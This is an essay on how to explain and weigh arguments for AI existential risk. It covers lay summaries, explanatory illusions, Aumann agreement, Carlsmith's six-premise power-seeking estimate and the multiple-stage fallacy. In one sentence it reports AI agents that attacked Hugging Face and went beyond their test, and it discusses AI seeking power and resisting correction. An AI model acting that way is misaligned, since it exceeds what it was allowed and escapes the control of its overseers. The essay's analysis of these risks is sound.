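*The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay*, a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers who shorten the case for newcomers cut words without asking which ideas the reader already has and which of the others matter. ("Yud" is Yudkowsky, and effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible.) Its author admits to relying mostly on instinct and conversations with people outside the field.

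A friend of the author made a poster for the campaign group Pause AI that contrasted a narrow AI, which learns chess by playing it, with a general AI, which invents a chess AI and uses it as a tool. The author's partner took this to mean that a general AI is an AI that makes chess AIs. The poster was short, but it included a side detail and left out the main difference, which is that a general system can do many kinds of task.

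Another exhibit used the question of whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The author thought this too abstract and suggested asking whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists. One reader found the orangutan version more direct, since people are inventing something that may overpower them. Another thought both versions failed because apes never invented humans, and evolution is a poor guide to what happens when a company trains a machine. Answering that objection takes much longer than reading either question.

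The author also rewrote a summary by Grace and Nathan Young, in four points:

1. People have mostly developed technology by understanding the systems it depends on.
2. Machine learning produces AI systems that do what their makers want without anyone telling them how, so people often don't know why they behave as they do.
3. They could therefore easily behave in unexpected and unwanted ways.
4. If a system is powerful, the result could be catastrophic.

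This is much easier to follow than most versions, but it leaves out the step in the basic case where the AI might pursue goals, and so gives no reason to think that it would resist correction or seek power. A reader who accepts all four points has learnt only that a powerful machine might go badly wrong. She may reasonably reply that doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anybody knew how it worked, and that owners can usually switch off a machine that goes wrong. To answer her, the defender has to restore the part about goals that made the original hard to read.

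One commenter suggested avoiding the difficulty by telling people that AI would let a dictator rule without anyone's cooperation. He thought the AI would realistically depose the dictator, but that people would find this hard to believe and that the more believable story might lead to the same policies. It might, but the people it persuaded would have accepted a different argument. If they later decided that good laws could keep AI out of dictators' hands, they would have no reason left to worry.

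Even the improved summaries may reach few people. One commenter, a drama teacher and quiz host, guessed that ten of the hundred or so people he regularly meets would understand the examples if they spent 20 seconds on them. Another wrote that explainers should expect to fail at first and adjust what they say to the other person's replies, rather than look for a perfect message.

### When the explainer does not understand

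A familiar maxim holds that if you can't explain something simply, you don't understand it. Good evidence supports a related claim, that people often think they can explain things when they can't. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learnt to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them. After that they tried to answer a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could answer, and read an expert's account. They also rated their understanding again.

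Ratings were lower after the explanation than before it. Gaviria and Corredor report a drop of 0.49 standard deviations, which other researchers had calculated from two of the original studies. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating before the explanation was higher than about 69 per cent of the ratings after it. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

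Researchers have since found the illusion with social policies and historical events as well as gadgets. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, found it in children too, testing 48 from each of three school years, beginning with kindergarten. Education does not remove it. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overrated how well they could explain the subject they had studied, but not how well they could explain everyday things such as WiFi.

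The graduates' result should worry anyone who has spent years reading about AI danger. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who pairs a phone with a speaker may feel he knows how Bluetooth works. Similarly, a defender may know when to bring up instrumental convergence but be unable to explain how training would produce a system that seeks power. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may count whatever they could easily look up as their own knowledge. Someone who says "It's all in the Sequences" may be right but not remember how the argument goes.

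A sceptic can have the same illusion. A sceptic who says engineers would notice and correct a dangerous system can try writing down what they would notice, in which tests, and how they would know the correction had worked.

But Rozenblit and Keil asked for full explanations, not short ones. A participant who could not explain step by step how a zip works learnt something about the limits of his knowledge. He would have learnt much less from failing to explain it in ten words. The experiments therefore support expecting a defender to be able to explain each step of the argument at some length, but they give little support to Zoellner's demand for two sentences.

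There is also some doubt about what the fall in the ratings means. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three experiments in which people who tried to explain how a zip works afterwards claimed to know less about how snow forms. Trying to explain one thing may make people more modest about everything they know, so a defender who feels less sure after an hour of hard questions has not necessarily found a flaw in the argument.

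### How quickly ideal reasoners would agree

The sceptic can base a more ambitious argument on a mathematical theorem. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two ideal reasoners have the same prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

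Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, gives an example in a 2015 talk, *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*. A stranger is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. Alice learns the stranger's sex and Bob learns the stranger's age. Suppose the stranger is an old woman. Alice is then 100 per cent confident that the stranger is a woman, and Bob is 50 per cent confident. When Alice announces her number, Bob realises that she could only be so sure if she had learnt that the stranger was a woman, so he moves to 100 per cent as well. Because they share a prior, he can infer what she knows from her number, without her giving any reasons.

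The proof is short. Alice and Bob's common knowledge leaves open a set of situations. If Alice's credence is common knowledge, it must be the same in all of those situations, so it equals the average over them. The same goes for Bob's. Both credences are averages of the same thing over the same situations, weighted by the same prior, so they are equal.

Aaronson at first suspected that the theorem had little to do with real disagreements because the conversation might take absurdly long. Alice and Bob would agree if they told each other everything they knew, but nobody has time for that. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), he tried to prove that this was the obstacle, and found that it wasn't. Let Alice and Bob take turns announcing their current credences, each updating on what the other has just said. They will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at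 most

1/(δε²) messages.

To get within 25 percentage points with a probability of 75 per cent, they need at most 64 messages. To get within 10 points with a probability of 90 per cent, they need at most 1,000. These limits do not depend on how much they know.

Two people with a shared prior can exchange only a limited number of messages while they still disagree. The limit comes from the square of a person's credence, averaged over everything the prior allows. This average cannot fall as the person learns more, and it cannot exceed 1 because no credence does. Aaronson shows that whenever the two are more than ε apart with a probability of at least δ, the next message raises the average by more than δε². This can therefore happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

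An announced credence could have endless decimal places, and so carry unlimited information, but the bound does not depend on this. Aaronson proved a bound of the same form for two-bit messages, in which each speaker reports a credence as "high", "medium" or "low" compared with what an eavesdropper would guess. His proof allows for up to 3,072 times as many messages, though he did not try to make that figure small.

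If defenders and sceptics were like Alice and Bob, defenders could not blame the disagreement on a lack of time to pass on everything they know. But the result does not imply that a good argument is short, because Alice and Bob exchange no arguments and each trusts the other's number.

Two people can agree quickly without having found the truth. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin, look only at their own, and estimate the probability that the coins match. Both say 50 per cent, so they agree at once, though together they have enough information to be certain. Someone who knows how engineers train AI and someone who knows how companies behave under competition might likewise both say 10 per cent. They would have to exchange reasons to find out what their combined knowledge implies. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Aaronson's work left open the question of under what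 conditions such an agreed estimate is roughly correct.

### Where people differ from Alice and Bob

Aaronson came to think that the common prior was the most faulty assumption. He wrote that children at Sunday school are acquiring their priors, not updating a prior over all possible religions that they share with everyone else. People who disagree about AI also start from different priors. When the sceptic hears "60 per cent", he can't work backwards to the defender's evidence, because part of that number comes from a prior he does not share. Reasoners without a common prior may still be able to agree, but in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) they first build one, which takes more messages.

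Different priors do not fully justify refusing to change one's mind. In his talk, Aaronson describes an argument by the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson that being born as oneself rather than as the other person is just one more fact to take into account. A defender of the case for AI danger might ask what she would think if she had spent her career studying failed predictions of disaster, and a sceptic might ask what he would think if he had spent his training models and being surprised by them.

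Alice and Bob also have unlimited computing power. If a description of the world takes 10,000 bits, they need a prior over 2 to the power of 10,000 possible worlds, and must update it after every message. Aaronson found a procedure that lets reasoners with limited computing power imitate them, and the computation required does not grow with how much they know. But it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is already about 260,000 for the modest target of 64 messages. He called the procedure impractical. People cannot work out everything that follows from another person's number, or even from their own beliefs, and a long explanation spells out some of it for them.

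Finally, Alice and Bob are honest and rational, and each knows this about the other. A sceptic about AI danger, by contrast, may suspect that a defender is exaggerating to get attention or has talked himself into his view, and the defender may suspect the sceptic of protecting his career. Neither will change his own estimate much on hearing the other's, so they need reasons they can check for themselves, and checking takes time.

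People in real conversations fall far short of the ideal. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent and Alice puts it at 90. If they were ideal reasoners with a common prior, she would expect him to move, on average, all the way to 90. In practice she would be pleased if he moved to 15. Aaronson says he has seen something closer to the ideal among mathematicians, who argue furiously at a blackboard and five minutes later argue just as furiously for each other's positions. Political opponents, at best, give ground a little at a time, as if haggling.

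### Slow because unfamiliar, or slow because confused

A listener two hours into the case for AI danger can check whether her earlier questions have stayed answered. If the ideas are only unfamiliar, she will stop asking about training once she understands it and move on to new questions about goals. If the argument is confused, the same question will keep coming back in different words, often because a term has changed its meaning. When arguing that present AI has goals, for example, a defender might use "goal" to mean anything a system tends to do, then use it to mean something the system would fight to protect when he explains how AI could cause a catastrophe. She should ask him to choose one meaning and go through both steps again.

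The explanation should also get shorter when the listener has the right background. The biologist needs only a sentence to explain the point to the physicist. The case for AI danger should go faster with an engineer who trains models, even one who rejects the conclusion. If it goes quickly only with people who already believe it, a lack of background knowledge is probably not why it takes longer with others.

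The defender can also write out the step he finds hardest to explain, showing how each cause leads to the next, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did with zips. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete, so a gap is nothing to be ashamed of. To expose false understanding, Heck recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before they see the data. A defender could write down how he expects the next generation of AI systems to behave if his step is right, and how he expects them to behave if it is wrong. If he understands the step, he should be able to do this for the parts of the case that concern systems people can already build.

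The critic of lay summaries imagines asking a newcomer to repeat the argument, and considers what she would have to say to convince him that she had understood. Listeners can use the same test. If a listener can state the argument in a form its defender accepts, and then name the premise she rejects, she has finished the slow part, which is understanding the argument, even though she is unconvinced. The two can then spend their time on that premise. If many careful listeners have tried and the defender accepts none of their summaries, he is probably the one who is confused.

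## Whether a longer argument is less likely to be true

A listener who understands every step of a long argument may still distrust it because it has so many steps. This worry motivates Zoellner's two-sentence rule. He wrote in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* (2024) that the longer an argument is, the more details have to be true and the more likely its author is to have made a mistake.

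By this rule he found no strong arguments for AI danger. He calls long lists of claims, such as Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, "bad" arguments and ignores them. A "weak" argument is roughly that AI will be powerful, powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and so AI could destroy us. He allows the weak arguments one bit of evidence in total, because he thinks most of them are the same argument in different words.

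One bit doubles the odds. Zoellner started from 13 per cent, the figure on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, for the chance that AI wipes out humanity before 2100. He wrote that one bit would take him to 30 per cent, but that is a slip:

(13 : 87) × 2 = 26 : 87, which is a credence of 23 per cent.

His 30 per cent is the new odds written as a decimal (26 divided by 87), not a probability. The correct probability is 23 per cent, which suits his case better. He meant his estimate as a generous upper limit, since it assumes that nobody betting on Manifold had already heard that AI might be dangerous. But he gives no reason for counting the weak arguments as one bit of evidence, and two bits would raise the probability to 37 per cent.

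Commenters also doubted the 13 per cent figure. Nobody can collect winnings after human extinction, so a trader does best to bet against it whatever she believes. Zoellner answered that people betting play money probably say what they think, and that surveys of experts give similar results. That is a fair defence, but it implies that the market is little more than another survey.

He ignores long lists because people notice whatever supports their own view. If someone hands him a hundred reasons for worry, he can write down a hundred reasons for hope. He is right that the length of such a list is poor evidence. If a worried writer would have found a hundred reasons whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio for finding a hundred is close to 1. But one of the hundred may still be a good reason. A jury that ignored a prosecutor's exhibits because prosecutors nearly always bring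 many would also ignore any fingerprint evidence among them.

### What to count

Zoellner offered an argument about nuclear power as a model of a strong argument. He argued that nuclear power costs more than solar only because regulators require it to be "as safe as possible", so it can never become cheaper than kinds of power that don't face the same rule. He then suggested that a doubter might ask how much of the cost comes from regulation, whether any country has built nuclear plants for less, and how safe is safe enough. Answering those questions properly would take a long report. A doubter can learn from his short version what to look up, which is useful, but the argument depends on the answers as much as a longer version would.

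One commenter held that an argument's probability depends on its "Platonic form", meaning the argument stripped to the premises it needs, and not on the length of the stated version. He still called Zoellner "right for not quite the right reasons", because he thought the full case for AI danger does need many premises, not all of them highly probable. That part of Zoellner's rule survives, but applying it means counting and weighing the premises, which a two-sentence limit makes harder.

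Some questions also have no short answer. Another commenter compared the dispute to people arguing, before anyone had invented the engine, about whether a person could survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour. Whether a driver survives depends on the boat, the driver and the competition. He thought the arguments for survival were as incomplete as those for doom, and that a better estimate would require discussing particular kinds of AI and ways of controlling them.

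### Hume on long sums

The idea behind Zoellner's rule is much older than AI. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume observed that people can make mistakes in applying the rules of arithmetic, even though the rules themselves are certain. An accountant's total is therefore only probable, and its probability depends on his experience and the length of the account. Hume argued that each small addition must also carry some doubt, because a long sum is only a series of small ones and would be certain if they all were.

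A modern version of the calculation takes an argument with ten steps, all of them necessary. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and they are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × ... × 0.9 (ten times) = 0.35, or 35 per cent.

A person who finds every step convincing should therefore think that the argument probably contains a mistake. This is the best reason to be wary of long arguments. But how likely each step is to be true matters at least as much as the number of steps. Ten independent steps that are each 99 per cent likely to be true have about a 90 per cent chance of all being true, while two that are each 50 per cent likely have only a 25 per cent chance.

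Hume then argued that when we judge how reliable our reasoning is, we must admit that this judgement might be mistaken, and so might our judgement of that judgement. He thought each new doubt would weaken the original belief until nothing remained of it. That doesn't follow mathematically, because each doubt can be smaller than the last. If the first leaves 90 per cent of a belief, the second 99 per cent of what is left, the third 99.9 per cent, and so on for ever, about 89 per cent of the belief survives. Reassessing our own reliability can also raise our confidence.

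Hume did not accept the sceptical conclusion, and said that nobody ever had sincerely and constantly. He also described how people gain confidence in long reasoning. A mathematician trusts a new proof more each time he goes over it, more again when his friends approve, and most of all when the learned world agrees. Merchants rely on the way their accounts are set out as well as on the accountant's skill. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk enters every payment twice, which doubles the length of the accounts but makes them more reliable because the two totals have to match.

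He also thought that the effort of following a subtle argument weakens belief in it. An argument that would convince people in history or politics has little influence in metaphysics, he wrote, even when they understand it perfectly. If he was right, someone who loses conviction in the third hour of the case for AI danger may be tired rather than have found a weak step.

### Six premises and 5 per cent

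*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to do this arithmetic for AI. It estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power in ways nobody intended. The probability given for each premise assumes that the premises above it are true. The last column shows the product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Chance that all so far hold |
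|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
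| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rates four of the six premises as more likely than not and the other two at 40 per cent each, yet the chance that all six are true comes to only about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. Raising just the two 40 per cent figures to 57 per cent would be enough to double the original estimate.

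Carlsmith claims little precision. When he used low and high guesses in the calculation, the answer ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. He also mentions that most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

This argument is too long to consider under Zoellner's rule. But Carlsmith's estimates of 5 per cent and "more than 10 per cent" both fall within Zoellner's range of 2 to 20 per cent. They differ less about the danger than about what a respectable argument for it looks like and how to describe the result, since Zoellner calls his range very low and Carlsmith calls his 5 per cent disturbing.

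### Steps that tend to be true together

Multiplying ten probabilities of 90 per cent together assumes that the steps are independent, but steps in an argument about the future seldom are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that an argument for catastrophe has ten steps. Each step has a 90 per cent chance of being true if control is hard, and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy.

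Each step, taken alone, has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If control is hard, all ten steps are true 35 per cent of the time, and if it is easy they almost never are. The two cases are equally likely, so the chance that all ten are true is half of 35 per cent, or about 17 per cent. That is nearly 180 times the one chance in 1,024 obtained by multiplying the ten 50 per cent chances as if the steps were independent.

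The difference arises because the early steps are evidence about the later ones. Anyone who learnt that the first nine were true could be almost sure that control was hard, and should then give the tenth a probability of 90 per cent. Carlsmith intends his probabilities to work this way. He gives 65 per cent to the trillion-dollar damage partly because by then he is assuming that people want such systems and that safe ones are hard to build.

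Correlation between its steps can keep a long argument from having a tiny probability, but the whole argument can't be more likely than its least likely step. If a sceptic gives one necessary premise a 3 per cent chance, even assuming the others are true, he should give the whole argument at most 3 per cent, however correlated the premises are. He may be wrong about that premise, but he doesn't need to examine the others to justify doubting the argument.

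### Cutting a forecast into slices

Almost any forecast can be made to look unlikely by dividing it into enough parts. For rain to fall on a whole street of a hundred houses, it must fall on every house. Someone who gave each house a 30 per cent chance of rain and multiplied the chances would conclude that it almost never rains on the whole street, and by the same method that the whole street almost never stays dry.

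If several houses share the same weather, the chance of rain on all of them and the chance of rain on none cannot both be nearly zero. An argument for AI danger should be tested in the same way, because a safe outcome can also look like a long series of necessary steps: engineers must learn to control AI, companies must pay for the safe version, rivals must not cut corners, and governments must notice when they do. If a method gives a tiny chance of catastrophe from one list and a tiny chance of safety from the other, the method is wrong. Carlsmith tried something like this by rewriting his premises as ways in which people might escape catastrophe, and got about a 95 per cent chance of escape. This is only a weak check, because he had tried to make the two versions agree.

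Yudkowsky calls the general mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example, examined in detail in *Multiple stage fallacy* on the reference site Arbital, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him at best an even chance at each. Six halves multiplied together come to just under 2 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent.

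Arbital accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in August 2015. The mistake was more likely in the later stages. A Trump who had already won four times would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind, and people find it hard to imagine how much that many surprises would change their minds. The last stage was also unnecessary, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention.

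People also avoid extreme probabilities. If each of ten steps really has a 98 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, there is an 82 per cent chance that all ten are true. A forecaster who thinks 98 sounds overconfident and writes 90 instead will get 35 per cent. Each step he adds lowers his answer further, so someone who wants a low answer has a reason to keep adding them. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, claims that estimates of the chance of AI takeover made this way are systematically too low, though its author was only 75 per cent confident of being largely right.

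Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should use the method at all goes too far. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, and some outcomes do need many things to go a particular way. A couple who want to sell one house, buy another and move in before Christmas should account for how many people have to sign something. Silver's forecast is weak evidence against the method, because it became famous for failing, and events with a 2 per cent chance do happen about one time in fifty.

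Carlsmith tried to guard against the fallacy. He condensed his argument to three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits that this offers limited reassurance, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also warns that a very short argument can hide how many assumptions it depends on. For example, "AI will take over" is one premise, but anyone who estimates its probability directly has to combine all six of Carlsmith's judgements without having them spelled out.

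### Many routes to the same disaster

So far the argument has been conjunctive, meaning that every step is necessary. In a disjunctive argument any one of several routes is enough, so adding routes makes the conclusion more likely. Zoellner, for example, dismissed a commenter's long reply by counting about ten claims in it, supposing that each was 75 per cent likely, and multiplying the probabilities to get about 5 per cent (the product is nearer 6). The commenter answered that some of the claims were alternatives. If all ten had been alternatives, and any one was enough, the same figures would have made the conclusion almost certain.

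Another commenter made an openly disjunctive argument. He argued that AI could cause a mass extinction event in dozens of independent ways, each with a chance of around 10 per cent, so the chance that at least one occurs is over 99 per cent. It takes 44 such ways to reach that figure. He added that some people might survive. Zoellner replied that AI can also prevent a mass extinction event in dozens of ways.

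Zoellner's reply shows that counting items on a list proves nothing, but it doesn't follow that the two lists cancel out. Using one AI to deflect an asteroid would not stop another from helping somebody make a virus. Zoellner doesn't mention two worse problems with the disjunctive case, both of which critics also raise against multiplication. First, small errors in the estimates compound. If each of the 44 ways has a 1 per cent chance instead of 10, the chance that at least one happens falls from 99 per cent to 36. Second, the ways are not independent if most of them need the same thing to happen. For example, forty stories about what an AI does after escaping human control cannot together be more likely than the escape.

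Adding routes to catastrophe is worthwhile when they avoid a disputed premise. The same commenter mentioned three that do not require an AI to have goals of its own: a person uses a narrow AI to design a virus, an AI that runs much of the world makes a catastrophic error, or a race to build AI weapons leads to a world war. Someone who agrees with Grace that useful AI systems may lack strong goals can't dismiss these routes for that reason. But they are different dangers, so they don't make the basic case more probable. Carlsmith leaves such scenarios out of his estimate, so someone who also fears them should reach a higher total than he did.

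### A short argument with an ambiguous word

If short arguments were safer, philosophers ought to be able to find a sound two-premise argument for AI danger. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, tried to reconstruct one from the literature:

1. AI that is far more intelligent than people is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
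3. So such an AI is an existential risk for humanity.

"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" argues that the two premises of the standard argument for AI danger are both true if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and there the word means a greater degree of the general intelligence people have. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and there the word means skill at achieving whatever goal one has been given. An argument that changes the meaning of a word partway through is invalid, even if each step sounds plausible.

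Müller and Cannon then try giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If it means general intelligence, they doubt the second premise. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone raised to care only about counting grains of sand might come to see that this was silly, and a much more intelligent AI could presumably do the same. If it means skill at achieving a given goal, they doubt the first premise. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, but a chess program has no information about anything outside its board, and Müller and Cannon ask how it could come to threaten humanity.

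Neither objection is decisive. An AI that can reconsider its goals might not end up with goals that are good for people. Carlsmith gives the example of a system built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would not convince it that it should win, let alone that it should reduce poverty. The comparison with chess programs has also become less convincing, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face went well outside the test they had been given, although they came nowhere near escaping human control permanently.

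Müller and Cannon's criticism of the two-line version still stands. Its defenders must say what they mean by "intelligence", which makes the argument longer. Carlsmith says very little about intelligence in his premises. He specifies systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as science, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power over people would help them. A sceptic can look for each of these in a real system. Six premises give him more places to disagree than two, but he can tell which claims he is disputing.

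### When the argument may be wrong

An argument's conclusion can be likely even when its steps are unlikely to all be true. Someone who believes it is Tuesday because a horoscope mentioned Tuesdays has a terrible argument but will still be right one day in seven. To judge how likely a conclusion is, a listener needs to consider both the quality of the argument and how likely the conclusion would be if the argument failed.

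The standard treatment is by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

An expert's report supplies only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the report contains no serious mistake. Readers have to estimate the rest themselves.

Suppose a writer argues that AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A reader thinks the argument is long and difficult and gives it a 30 per cent chance of being sound. If it isn't sound, she would put the danger at 2 per cent. Her estimate is:

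0.5 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.164, or 16.4 per cent.

Suppose the writer adds more doubtful steps, and she halves the chance that the argument is sound, to 15 per cent. Her estimate drops to 9.2 per cent. Even if she became certain that the argument was worthless, it would drop only to 2 per cent, which is what she would believe without the argument. A longer chain of doubtful steps should therefore pull her back towards that figure, not towards zero. The exception, which James's reference illustrated, is when a bad argument is itself a sign that no better one exists.

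Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent also covers only the case in which all six premises are true. He points out that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of them were false. For instance, companies might deploy dangerous systems that don't look attractive, or people might build them out of curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

The formula affects reassuring arguments even more. Imagine a report which concludes that AI has only one chance in a million of causing a catastrophe. A reader thinks the report has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious error, and that the danger would be 5 per cent if it did:

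0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or about one chance in 2,000.

Although the reader trusts the report almost completely, her estimate is 500 times as high as the report's, because nearly all of the remaining danger comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

Before physicists began using the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, some people feared it would produce a kind of matter that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. It relied mainly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout history without destroying the stars. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times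 the risk the analysis reported.

The argument that the accelerator was safe did contain an error. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody is left to make observations on a planet that has been destroyed. They corrected for this and found the risk to be even lower, less than one in a trillion a year. The conclusion survived the error, which is a good reason not to treat an error in an argument as proof of the opposite view. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticises a physicist who spoke of probabilities below one in 10 to the power of 40 when discussing the safety of a later accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, because the chance of a mistake in the safety assessment must be far greater than that.

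Allowing for flawed reasoning changes most AI sceptics' estimates only slightly. Someone who puts the danger at 3 per cent, thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that his reasoning is flawed, and would say 10 per cent if it were, should move to 4.4 per cent. Ord and colleagues note that possible errors matter most when an estimate is extremely low, and that the same doubt lowers extremely high estimates. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of doom because of a long argument has as much to justify as someone who puts the chance at one in a million. Both also need a figure for P(X|not A), which is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. People who disagree about AI will usually disagree about that figure too, since it depends on their priors.

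Adding to an argument can also make its conclusion more secure. When critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider might create a dangerous black hole, a 2008 safety analysis gave three replies. Any such black hole should evaporate at once. If black holes don't evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced some that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they neither evaporate nor stay charged, the age of certain dense stars shows that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter. Each reply covers the case where the previous one fails, so the full analysis is longer than any single reply and harder to overturn.

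A defender of the case for AI danger could do the same. Suppose the reader who arrived at 16.4 per cent hears a second argument that, if sound, would also put the danger at 50 per cent, and she again thinks it 30 per cent likely to be sound. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 51 per cent, and her estimate rises to about 26 per cent, even though she has listened for twice as long. If both arguments assume that AI will far surpass people, a flaw in that assumption would defeat them both, so the second should raise her estimate much less.

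## Whether a convincing argument is more likely to be true

Someone who follows every step of an argument and finds each one likely is still relying on his own sense of what sounds likely, which can fail badly. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, describes in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (reposted on Slate Star Codex in 2019) how, when he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history. It seemed so obviously correct that he hardly bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read the rebuttals, they seemed obviously correct too, and so did the replies to them, and so on for several more rounds.

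He escaped by reading other cranks. Each made a seemingly unanswerable case for a different origin of the Noah's flood story, such as the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor. They all convinced him, though they could not all be right. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and chose to believe the professors of archaeology. If somebody now brings him a new theory of the Bronze Age, he will not change his mind, even if it makes complete sense to him.

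### When a listener learns nothing from being convinced

Alexander calls this policy epistemic learned helplessness and defends it as correct probability theory. If arguments for true conclusions and arguments for false ones each convince him 80 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio for being convinced is 1, and he should keep the credence he started with.

He does not stress that failing to be convinced is equally uninformative. The same listener remains unconvinced 20 per cent of the time whether the conclusion is true or false, so that likelihood ratio is also 1. A sceptic who ignores the case for AI danger because clever people can prove anything therefore cannot count finding the case weak as evidence against the danger. If he gave the danger a 10 per cent chance before the conversation, he should still give it 10 per cent afterwards, whether or not he found the case convincing.

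A listener will seldom accept arguments for true and false conclusions at exactly the same rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an easily persuaded listener accepts 80 per cent of arguments for true conclusions and 60 per cent of arguments for false ones, and that before hearing an argument he gives its conclusion a 10 per cent chance of being true.

If he is convinced: (1 : 9) × 80/60 = 1.33 : 9, which is a credence of 12.9 per cent.

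If he is not: (1 : 9) × 20/40 = 0.5 : 9, which is a credence of 5.3 per cent.

A listener who rarely rejects an argument learns more from rejecting one than from accepting one. An obstinate listener, who accepts 10 per cent of the true conclusions and 2 per cent of the false ones, learns more when she is convinced. If she starts out giving a conclusion a 10 per cent chance of being true, she should raise that to 36 per cent if the argument convinces her, and lower it only to 9.3 per cent if it doesn't.

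People who want to learn something from finding an argument convincing therefore need to know how easily they are convinced. Alexander's experience suggests they could test this by reading the best cases for several incompatible theories and counting how many seem proven. Someone might read the best case that AI will probably destroy humanity, and then the best case that it will remain an ordinary tool. If he finishes each of them certain it is right, he shouldn't trust either feeling.

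Alexander himself applies the policy only in fields he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He thinks most people should apply it much more widely and refuse to let anyone talk them into a belief that sounds weird. But he admits that in some circles the belief that sounds weird is that astrology doesn't work. The policy leaves people with the beliefs they already had, so its results depend on those beliefs. Someone whose friends all expect AI doom may find it weird to doubt them. Deferring to experts is also harder with AI. Alexander could take his view of the Bronze Age from archaeologists who largely agree, but a listener who wants to do the same with AI has to choose between experts who disagree.

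Alexander is also glad that some people never learn to be helpless, since only they could discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong. A law student who commented on the essay gave a case where stubbornness did better. Nearly everyone involved in compulsory sterilisation in America had convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. When the Supreme Court upheld it in Buck v. Bell, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a justice the student thought wrong about everything else. Butler gave no reasons, so he may have seen a flaw in the arguments or just disliked their conclusion.

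### How unsound arguments come to sound good

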